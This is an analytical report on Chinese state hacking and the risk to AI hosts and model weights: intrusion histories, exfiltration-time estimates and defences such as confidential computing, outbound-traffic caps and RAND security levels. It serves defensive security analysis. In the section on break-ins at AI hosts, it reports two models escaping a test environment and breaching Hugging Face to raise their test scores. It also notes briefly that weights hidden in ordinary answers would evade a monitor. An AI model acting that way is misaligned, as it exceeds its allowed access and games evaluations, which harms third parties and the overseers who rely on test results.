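Hackers inside a carrier could copy every packet when a developer sends a new model between data centres, but if the transfer is encrypted, they could not read the weights from that copy alone. Modern web encryption also uses a fresh key for each connection, so stealing the developer's long-term key afterwards would not decrypt the copy.

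Encryption may not protect traffic for as long as it used to. According to a Financial Times investigation cited in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), US officials have revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic developed software that can break certain encryption standards. Depending on the standards, someone who obtained such software might be able to read traffic recorded years earlier.

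Silk Typhoon's methods come closest to reaching model weights because they produce valid credentials, and storage will decrypt a file for anyone whose credential it accepts. The BRICKSTORM intruders copied whole virtual machines, which at an AI host could also capture a server's disk and any keys stored on it. A large model usually sits in separate storage, so the intruders would then have to use those keys to reach the model before anyone changed them.

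### How long a theft would take

A model with one trillion parameters takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, if each parameter is stored in one byte. A hacker could send that out in about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. Storing each parameter in two bytes doubles these times, and using half a byte halves them, with some loss of quality.

Hackers have often stayed in networks for much longer than that. The calculation can be turned round to give the steady speed at which one terabyte would have left during some of the stays already described:

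| Intrusion | Time available | Speed needed |
|---|---|---|
| T-Mobile | At most 9 days | 10.3 megabits per second |
| Storm-0558, some mailboxes | 6 weeks | 2.2 |
| Littleton utility | 300 days | 0.31 |
| BRICKSTORM, average | 393 days | 0.24 |
| SK Telecom | 3.5 years | 0.07 |

Even the highest of these speeds is slower than many home connections. Intruders sometimes keep their access after they are discovered. In August 2025 Marc Rogers told Defense One that some networks had been struggling to evict Salt Typhoon for a year or more.

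So time alone would not have prevented a theft, but this calculation leaves out most of what makes theft difficult. Dwell time is counted from when hackers enter the network, and they may spend nearly all of it trying to reach the weights, or never reach them. SK Telecom's intruders are known to have taken only about 10 gigabytes despite their long access. But APT10 took hundreds of gigabytes in its older campaign of direct attacks, so a terabyte is not far beyond what Chinese hackers have stolen before.

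The calculation also assumes that nobody notices the copying, and how realistic that is depends on which system the file leaves from. A server that streams answers to 1,000 users at 200 characters per second each sends out about 1.6 megabits of text per second, or several times that with the extra data needed to deliver each fragment. An extra 100 megabits per second would stand out there, but an extra 1 megabit per second might not. On a storage system that moves training data all day, even the faster copy could look ordinary.

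This estimate leaves out some factors that would make the theft easier. Ten machines each sending 1 megabit per second would transfer the file in about nine days. An intruder with rights in a cloud account might also copy the file to another account at the same provider, over its fast internal network, and then take it out without hurrying.

Other factors favour the developer. A large model is usually split into many pieces, and a stolen copy is nearly useless if some are missing. The thief also needs software that can fit the pieces together and enough GPUs to run the model. By the end of a 93-day transfer, the developer may have released a better model.

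### Digital Realty and Comcast

The most direct public evidence that Chinese state hackers may have reached a company that houses AI systems concerns Digital Realty, one of the world's largest data-centre operators. Nextgov/FCW's *US agencies assessed Chinese telecom hackers likely hit data center* (June 2025) reported, based on one anonymous source, that CISA had listed the company as potentially compromised by Salt Typhoon. It also reported, based on two anonymous sources, that the NSA had judged the internet provider Comcast a likely victim.

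Comcast replied that it had worked with government agencies, monitored its network closely and found no evidence that Salt Typhoon had affected its "enterprise network". That term may not cover equipment on customers' premises. Claims Journal's *Chinese Group Hacks 'Edge' Devices in Ongoing Telecom Targeting* (July 2025) described a bulletin from the security firm Recorded Future, which had found hacked devices at internet addresses belonging to seven communications companies, including Comcast. Recorded Future thought the devices probably belonged to the companies' clients and did not say that the companies themselves had been breached. This is compatible with Comcast's denial and might explain the NSA's judgement, though nobody has confirmed a connection.

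Digital Realty did not respond to several requests for comment. It had more than 300 data centres in 25 countries and named Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia among its clients. Given those clients, its buildings very likely hosted AI workloads, but that is not evidence that hackers reached any of them.

The consequences depend on which systems the hackers reached, if any, and that is not public. If they got into the company's office email, they might have learned who rented which space. If they got into the equipment that connects tenants, they could have copied traffic that never crosses the open internet. Eric Hanselman, an analyst at S&P Global Market Intelligence, told Nextgov/FCW that this could include data moving between a tenant's storage and a cloud, and that such traffic "might have less robust protections". A developer would be exposed in this way if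 it encrypted its connections to the outside world but not those between its own machines.

The listing of Digital Realty as "potentially compromised" is weak evidence of a breach. The label gives a reason to contact a company but does not establish that a breach occurred, and the agencies' lists of victims did not match. The lack of confirmation is also weak evidence that nothing happened. One source told Nextgov/FCW that outside lawyers for two major American carriers had instructed incident response staff not to look for Salt Typhoon.

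### Break-ins at AI hosts

Confirmed break-ins at AI hosts are easier to find, but the known culprits are not Chinese spies. For example, Fireworks AI, which helps businesses run AI models and has more than 10,000 customers, discovered a breach on 6 October 2026 in which a well-known criminal group stole account and billing information, as well as secrets that give access to other systems, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

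On 23 October criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks AI's research and development machines. The next day they used the provider to reach those machines and run their own program. They got internal data, invoices, datasets and other AI-related data. Fireworks alerted customers to this second breach on 9 November, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The published description does not mention model weights or rule out that they were taken.

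The workspace company Notion then announced that the Fireworks breaches had affected some of its own customers. In the second breach, hackers moved from a cloud provider to an AI host and then to the data of the host's customers, much as APT10 moved from MSPs to their clients. The move from the provider to the host's machines took them one day.

Two other hosting companies lost customers' AI keys that autumn. Northflank, which runs other companies' applications and databases, told customers on 30 October to assume that hackers had decrypted their stored settings and to replace every key. Users had reported strangers spending on their AI accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026). At Railway, hackers exploited a zero-day in the systems that build customers' software. They stole AI keys and cloud credentials, and unauthorised use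 of the AI keys came to about $740,000, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*.

These keys let a thief use a model at someone else's expense but not download it. Stolen cloud credentials could be worse, because they may give access to whatever the customer stores in that cloud.

Nvidia's Brev service, through which customers use rented machines, had unauthorised activity over 16 days. The intruder may have obtained keys for logging in to customers' virtual machines, though an investigation found no evidence of misuse, according to Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys*. If one of those machines had held a valuable model, 16 days would have been enough to copy a terabyte at about 6 megabits per second.

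One case had no human attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which runs one of the largest collections of downloadable AI models. The models were searching for information to improve their scores on a cybersecurity test, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026). OpenAI said the models had not compromised any customer data.

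All this is good evidence that AI hosts have exploitable weaknesses, including in their suppliers. It reveals little about the best-defended systems, because a leading developer would not keep its most valuable model on a start-up's development machines.

### Chinese operations around AI

Publicly known Chinese operations have come close to AI developers but have not clearly targeted their models. In July 2026, a group that the security firm Proofpoint links to China wrote to American AI experts while posing as prominent people, including a former White House science official. The hackers invited the experts to join a made-up "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or contribute to a made-up Senate report on export controls. Anyone who replied received a link to a fake login page for OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service.

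Greig (2026) reports that the targets worked at universities, think tanks and law firms, although the article's headline, *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments*, mentions AI firms. The hackers also posed as an Anthropic employee (DiMolfetta, 2026, *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee*), but this does not mean they attacked the company. The campaign looks like an attempt to learn what the US government would do about AI and chips, though the hackers could have used a stolen cloud login for other purposes.

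In *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*, Ticong (2026) reported that Google had found hackers linked to China running AI inside cloud environments they had broken into. This gave them free computing power and kept their activity away from companies that might monitor it. Such hackers can therefore get into cloud accounts with enough computing power to run a model, but the finding is not evidence that they took a model from one.

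The BRICKSTORM intrusions, in which hackers took source code from American companies, may be a closer precedent. Google did not name the victims, so it is unknown whether any of them builds or hosts frontier models.

### The case for AI hosts as targets

The argument that AI hosts are likely targets has four premises:

1. The Chinese state wants something that AI hosts hold.
2. Its hackers are capable of breaking into companies like these.
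3. A break-in at a host would give them access to what they want.
4. The gain would justify the effort, given the other ways of getting it.

There is strong evidence for the motive. US intelligence agencies believe that China wants to be the world's most influential AI power by 2030 and is using "licit and illicit" means, including hacking, to get there, Lin told the congressional commission. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, and his warning does not show that China plans to steal them. Still, an intelligence service that sees a foreign model as a threat to its country's infrastructure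 has an obvious reason to want a copy to study, and software that can break encryption would give it another reason.

The capability premise is almost as well supported, given the break-ins at Microsoft, BeyondTrust and the American carriers. AI is probably making such break-ins faster. On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using Artex, an AI tool that automates attacks on many organisations, to breach several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI (relayed in AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026)). Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* argues that AI poses more risk by helping at every stage of an attack, which lets hackers cover more ground with fewer people, than by writing new exploits in bulk.

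Access is the weakest premise in the argument that these campaigns threaten model weights, but it is much stronger for other assets. An intruder would need to be deep inside a cloud or GPU provider to get near the weights without first stealing credentials. Using several providers adds places where this could happen, but most compromises would not reach the weights, and each provider may hold only some of the models.

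Stolen weights could be very valuable, because training a frontier model takes huge amounts of computing and expertise. But the thief still needs GPUs, which American export controls make harder for China to buy, and the model becomes less competitive as newer ones appear.

Prompts may be the better target for a spy. People paste contracts, code and draft policies into AI systems, and that material is useful as soon as someone reads it. A million prompts of 2,000 characters each take up about 2 gigabytes, which could be copied in less than four and a half hours at 1 megabit per second. The hackers in most of the earlier campaigns wanted this kind of information.

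### Cheaper routes

One objection is that China has easier ways to get the benefits of American models, such as distillation, in which a developer sends a model many questions and trains a second model to imitate the answers. In September 2026 the NSA, FBI and CISA said that six China-based companies had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic accused seven China-based labs of copying Claude through proxy networks and fake accounts, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

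If these accusations are right, the companies obtained much of what they wanted without breaking into a data centre. That reduces the need to steal model weights, but distillation is an imperfect substitute. It passes on only the abilities that show up in a model's answers, and it cannot copy a model that the developer has not made available. It also would not give an intelligence service other users' prompts. And the officers who want to know what Claude can do to Chinese networks are a different group from the companies that want a cheap competitor to it.

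Recruiting an insider is the other cheap route, and a more serious alternative to hacking, because an employee may already have access to the weights and know how they fit together. Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned that state-backed actors could pressure staff after they joined (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for internal risks. The companies evidently take the danger seriously, but fake applicants can also be after a salary, and the filing does not identify China as their sponsor.

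Recruiting an insider is risky for a spy agency. The recruit may refuse, confess or get caught, whereas a hacker in Shanghai who loses access can soon try again. China also has enough hackers to pursue several routes at once. Lin quoted a former FBI director's estimate that they would outnumber the bureau's cyber staff by at least fifty to one even if all of that staff worked only on China. China can also combine routes by having an insider describe the network to the hackers. The easier routes are therefore a good reason to expect fewer attacks on hosting firms, but not to expect none.

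### Are AI hosts better defended?

The other main objection is that the earlier victims were easy targets. Some carriers had routers with the password "cisco", while a large cloud company employs thousands of security specialists and a frontier AI developer knows that its model weights are worth stealing.

This is partly right. An intruder who relied on old router flaws would probably not reach a leading developer's weights. But Microsoft was also a large cloud company with many security specialists when Storm-0558 used its signing key, and a customer, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The industry also includes many smaller hosts, some of which were breached in late 2026.

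The developers don't claim to be secure against state hackers. The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. "Anthropic and OpenAI are not even fully at Rand SL-3," said Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security. Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its measures were insufficient against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, Mehta wrote. These judgements cover the developers and not the clouds they rent from, but a weakness in either is enough for a hacker.

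AI hosts are likely targets for ordinary espionage aimed at prompts, code, credentials and email, and Chinese hackers have probably tried to enter some of them already. Theft of frontier weights through a host is plausible but much less certain, and would most likely start with a stolen staff login or supplier's key rather than a tapped cable. The lack of a known case should lower this estimate only a little, because copying weights leaves the originals in place and several earlier victims learned of thefts only after the logs were gone.

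### Disruption of data centres

Hackers who wanted to stop an AI service would need control of something it cannot run without, such as the power, the cooling, the network settings or the cloud account. They would not need its weights, its encryption keys or much time to copy data. The data-centre operator and the carrier are therefore good routes to an outage, even though hackers would struggle to reach the weights through them.

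Volt Typhoon is the obvious model for disrupting AI hosts, because it attacked network consoles and may have been able to reach server-room cooling. Lin expects that in a crisis China would seek "selective paralysis", meaning enough disruption to slow American decisions and military movements. Lin lists cloud logistics platforms among the civilian systems China might map in preparation. AI hosts would become more attractive targets as the armed forces and their suppliers came to depend on them. Nobody has publicly attributed an outage at an AI data centre to Chinese hackers.

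The damage from an outage would depend on what the machines were doing. Idling 50,000 GPUs that rent for $2 an hour each would waste $100,000 an hour, or $16.8 million over a week. A training run saves its progress regularly, so it might lose only a few hours of work, unless the hackers had also erased the saved copies. Interrupting a model that hospitals or government offices were using could cause far more harm than the wasted rent.

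Spreading work over several cloud providers, as Anthropic does, makes a total outage less likely, because a company that loses one cloud can move at least some of its users to another. But it also raises the risk of theft, because every cloud that runs a model needs a copy of its weights, and a thief needs only one copy.

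## Which defences would have stopped the known intrusions

Several well-understood security measures would have blocked or exposed steps in the campaigns, but no single one covers them all. Hackers can also switch methods when a step is blocked. After Microsoft blocked the stolen signing key, Storm-0558 began phishing the same people almost at once.

### Narrow, short-lived supplier access

A supplier's technician can work on a customer's systems without permanent rights. The technician can ask for access to one machine, and once someone approves the request, the customer's system issues a credential that expires after an hour or two. The customer can also accept logins only from known addresses and from computers that hold a certificate. The National Cyber Security Centre recommends that larger organisations make similar checks on remote connections. During an incident, it advises cutting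 off suppliers' remote access until the customer is sure their systems are clean.

Limiting which systems each credential can access would have hampered APT10, which logged in to customers' machines with technicians' stolen passwords. It would probably have stopped the Treasury breach, because BeyondTrust's stolen key worked in a second Amazon account where it should not have worked. Carriers could also limit access through their private links with each other, which both Salt Typhoon and the LightBasin hackers exploited.

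An intruder could still wait for an approved session and take it over, or break into the system that grants approvals. Expiry also fails if an intruder can use the supplier's account to create new credentials, as Murky Panda did by adding its own secrets to customers' applications.

AI developers have had trouble with supplier access too. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key and used Anthropic models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. They had this access for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off Anthropic in April 2026. Nobody took model weights. Restricting the key to their assigned models would have helped, but making it expire might not have, since the contractors could have used the flaw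 to get another.

### Signing keys in hardware

A hardware security module could have kept Storm-0558 from obtaining the Microsoft signing key it used in 2023. The module creates a key inside a tamper-resistant device, which signs data for other computers but has no command for releasing the key. Regular automatic replacement would also have made Microsoft's key, created in 2016, useless well before 2023. Tamper-resistant hardware could have protected the SIM authentication keys that SK Telecom stored unencrypted.

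The weak point of a hardware security module is the computer allowed to request signatures. An intruder who controls that computer can have the module sign forged tokens without seeing the key, but only until they lose access. The Cyber Safety Review Board suggested adding secret data to genuine tokens so that forgeries made elsewhere could be detected. It acknowledged that traditional hardware modules may not cope with the largest services, but thought providers in that position should still isolate their keys and release them as little as possible.

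### Patched and separately managed routers

Patching and separate management would together have blocked the documented way Salt Typhoon created administrator accounts on Cisco routers. Patching closes known flaws. Separate management means that a router accepts administrators' commands only from a dedicated network, so nobody on the open internet can reach its login page. It also helps against some zero-days, because it does not depend on anyone knowing about the flaw. It cannot protect services that have to face the internet, such as VPN logins, and Volt Typhoon exploited flaws in those.

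The management network then becomes a target. The NSA and its partners reported that hackers had used the credentials of automated systems, such as those that back up router settings, to log in to other devices. A backup system has to reach every router, so an intruder who takes it over is already inside the management network.

### Logs the customer controls

Copies of logs stored separately, where intruders couldn't reach them, would have helped APT10's victims work out what they had lost. A log exposed the theft in the Storm-0558 case, so keeping logs is the only one of these measures proven to have worked in the campaigns against providers' customers.

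The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies record all access to customers' data, including access by their own staff, and give customers the records free for at least six months. Six months is less than half of the 393 days that the BRICKSTORM intruders went unnoticed on average. The Board thought that providers might need to keep some of the most valuable logs for ten years.

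Logs help less when intruders live off the land, and not at all when a carrier's router is copying the customer's traffic.

### End-to-end encryption

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient hold the keys, so neither the carrier nor a hacker inside it can read the message. This would have defeated MESSAGETAP and protected the content of the calls and texts that Salt Typhoon intercepted. It would not have hidden the call records or the lists of wiretap targets. Similarly, encrypting the connection between a program and its update server would have stopped most of the update hijackings, though not the one at Notepad++.

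Encrypted mail would have left Storm-0558 with 60,000 unreadable messages. Few organisations encrypt all their mail, because the provider can no longer search, filter or archive it. The hackers could also have attacked the officials' own devices, where the messages have to be readable.

### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data is meant to slow theft by intruders whom the measures above have failed to keep out or detect. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting the most valuable AI models, proposes hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave the area where the model weights are kept. Even an intruder who controls every computer in that area cannot raise the cap.

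To make the theft of a one-terabyte model take at least two years, a developer would have to cap outbound traffic at about 127 kilobits per second. If each user receives 200 characters of text per second, that serves 79 people at once, which is enough for a research team but far too few for a public product. Serving 1,000 such users takes 1.6 megabits per second, and a thief using all of that capacity could remove the model in 58 days.

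Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to be sent out. They suggest reducing that output by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answers. A thief could still compress the weights, take parts of them from several servers or physically remove a disk. Hiding the weights inside ordinary answers would evade a monitor, but the cap would still apply.

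Such a cap would have made little difference to the known campaigns, because the hackers mostly wanted emails, passwords and records that take up little space. The main exception is Cloud Hopper, where they sometimes rushed to copy large archives before being evicted.

### The campaigns against the measures

In this table, "stops" means the measure would probably have blocked a step the hackers relied on, "reduces" means they would have reached or learned less, and "reveals" means the victim would have had a good chance of noticing. A dash means little or no effect. Except for the State Department's log, the entries are judgements about what would have happened, and they assume the hackers would have kept the same methods.

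| Campaign | Narrow supplier access | Hardware keys, replaced often | Patched, separately managed routers | Customer's own logs | End-to-end encryption | Outgoing-data limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Hopper | Reduces | – | – | Reveals | – | Reduces |
| Call-record thefts | Reduces (roaming links) | Reduces (SIM keys) | – | – | Reduces (texts) | – |
| Volt Typhoon | Reduces | – | Stops entry through known flaws | Reveals | – | – |
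| Storm-0558 | – | Stops | – | Reveals | Reduces | – |
| Hijacked updates | – | – | Reduces | Reveals | Stops most | – |
| Salt Typhoon | Reduces | – | Stops known entry | – | Reduces | – |
| Silk Typhoon | Stops (Treasury) | Reduces | – | Reveals | – | – |

Signed updates, which would have stopped the hijackings in every documented case if programs had checked them properly, are not among the six measures.

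### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to protect prompts and weights in the host's memory while a model runs. End-to-end encryption cannot protect them there because the model is one of the endpoints, where data is decrypted. With confidential computing, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so the provider can start or stop the machine but sees only encrypted data if it reads that memory.

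The developer also needs to know that it is sending its weights to a protected machine and not to an imitation. The chip settles this through a process called attestation:

1. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the code that the machine has loaded.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer can vouch for.
3. The developer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the code it approved.
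4. If both are correct, the developer sends the key that decrypts the weights.

Confidential computing prevents a provider's administrator, or a hacker who has stolen that administrator's password, from reading a customer's data. The BRICKSTORM intruders copied whole virtual machines, which would have given them only an encrypted disk without the key. Confidential computing does not stop someone who logs in as the developer or finds a flaw in the approved code, and the provider can still switch the machine off.

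The available hardware has gaps. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so an intruder who breaks that protection could expose the GPU as well. An intruder might also get data out by combining several operations that are each authorised.

The manufacturers do not promise protection from physical attacks, and academic researchers demonstrated several in 2025. In these attacks, including one called TEE.fail, they placed an inexpensive device between a server's processor and its memory to observe or alter the encrypted traffic. In some cases they recovered attestation keys, which an attacker could use to pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. All of these attacks required physical access to the server, so a hacker working from abroad, as the intruders in the known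 campaigns did, could not carry them out, but a data-centre technician recruited by an intelligence service could.

### RAND's scale and the work on its highest level

People who discuss how well AI developers should protect their models mostly use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND's 2024 report. Its five levels describe the attackers that a system can probably withstand:

| Security level | Attacker |
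|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Individual professional hackers looking for an opportunity |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those organisations, in their top-priority operations |

The level of security a carrier needs depends on the attacker's resources, which can be far greater than a single intrusion requires. Salt Typhoon used default passwords to get into some equipment, which an amateur could have tried. A carrier that had fixed only those passwords would still have been unprepared for the attacks the group's sponsors could mount next.

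In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach Security Level 5 (SL5), the top of the scale Nevo helped create. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that developers may need help from their country's intelligence and security agencies at the upper end of SL4 and at SL5.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is the most detailed public attempt to specify SL5. The non-profit task force that produced it, founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach this level within six months of deciding to. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. This first version concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

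Under the draft, the developer's network has no outside connection. The weights stay in enclaves, each within a single building, and data that exceeds the outgoing cap moves between enclaves on encrypted disks. Other links between sites pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. These rules apply to every site on the network, so a developer could not avoid the rules by renting a data centre.

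Such isolation would close the remote routes the known campaigns used, but it would also rule out selling access to the model over the internet. The draft is mainly for developers whose models do AI research internally. It leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, and whether even doubly encrypted long-distance links can withstand attack by a state.

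### What AI developers promise

The draft lists the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic among the contributors it acknowledges. It says this does not mean they endorse everything in it, and neither company has committed to SL5 by taking part.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends protection against theft even by top-tier states, which "would likely mean security roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic does not commit to following this recommendation unless it can be confident that its relevant competitors are following it too. In the policy's stricter first version, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s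 RSP v3.0* recounts.

Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That is a reasonable argument about pausing but a less persuasive reason to put off better security, because a company can strengthen its defences without waiting for anyone. The argument still has some force if a rival has an equally capable model with weaker protection, since a thief would target the rival instead. If Anthropic's model is the best available, its security matters whatever its rivals do.

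In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) writes that it hopes to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" but cannot guarantee any particular level of protection against future attackers. By 19 October it had built prototypes of isolated environments and planned to run some models in such environments soon. It had given less attention to their physical security.

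The public commitments barely cover hosts. In October Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of the platforms its models run on, saying these mattered more as it built its own data centres and ran more work directly on physical machines. Those goals address part of the problem, but Anthropic did not promise that Amazon, Google or any other host would meet a stated level of security. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists a study of using confidential computing throughout model development as a candidate project in February. The company did not choose it as one of its two projects in April, though it may be working on the study elsewhere.

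It is also unclear whether the commitments cover a host's own staff. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was adopting so that it no longer covered sophisticated or state-compromised insiders (Anthropic, 2026). A rewritten policy replaced that text in February 2026. The company now promises protections at least as rigorous as its existing ones, but this does not by itself add protection against those insiders.

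### What the measures cost, and who pays

Isolation would slow research the most. Developers increasingly want to train one model across several sites, which have to exchange large amounts of data continually. Thiergart and colleagues concede that their rules might make this infeasible. They suggest carrying disks between the sites once a day, but call the idea speculative. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. Most of its later work on isolated networks went into prototypes to measure how much such networks would reduce productivity.

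The other measures mainly burden operations. Approving every supplier login delays urgent repairs, and updating routers interrupts service. Replacing keys can also go wrong. A manual key change contributed to a major outage at Microsoft, but automation makes the process easier and safer. Keeping logs requires storage and people to read them, and hardly affects researchers.

The company that can fix a weakness is often not the one that suffers from it. Suppose a supplier with 300 customers could make its access to their systems safer for $2 million a year, and that this would cut each customer's expected losses by an average of $20,000 a year, or $6 million in total. If the supplier's own losses fell by only $500,000, it would lose money by making the change. The customers could cover the cost for about $6,700 each a year, but each would prefer that the others paid.

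The Cyber Safety Review Board wanted cloud companies to take responsibility for what happens to their customers. It also suggested that the US government use its contracts to make them report suspected state intrusions. Giving providers this responsibility makes sense where only they can act, as with Microsoft's signing key. A provider may raise its prices to cover the cost, but then all its customers share it.

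A leading AI developer has more bargaining power than most customers, because a host may depend on it for much of its income. The developer could demand narrow access, complete logs and confidential computing in its contracts, and require the host to impose the same terms on subcontractors, as Thiergart and colleagues recommend. A small AI company renting a few machines has to accept whatever the host offers. Even the largest developers cannot get new chip protections quickly, because these take years to design. Developers have to persuade the chip makers, and perhaps pay them, long before they need the protections.
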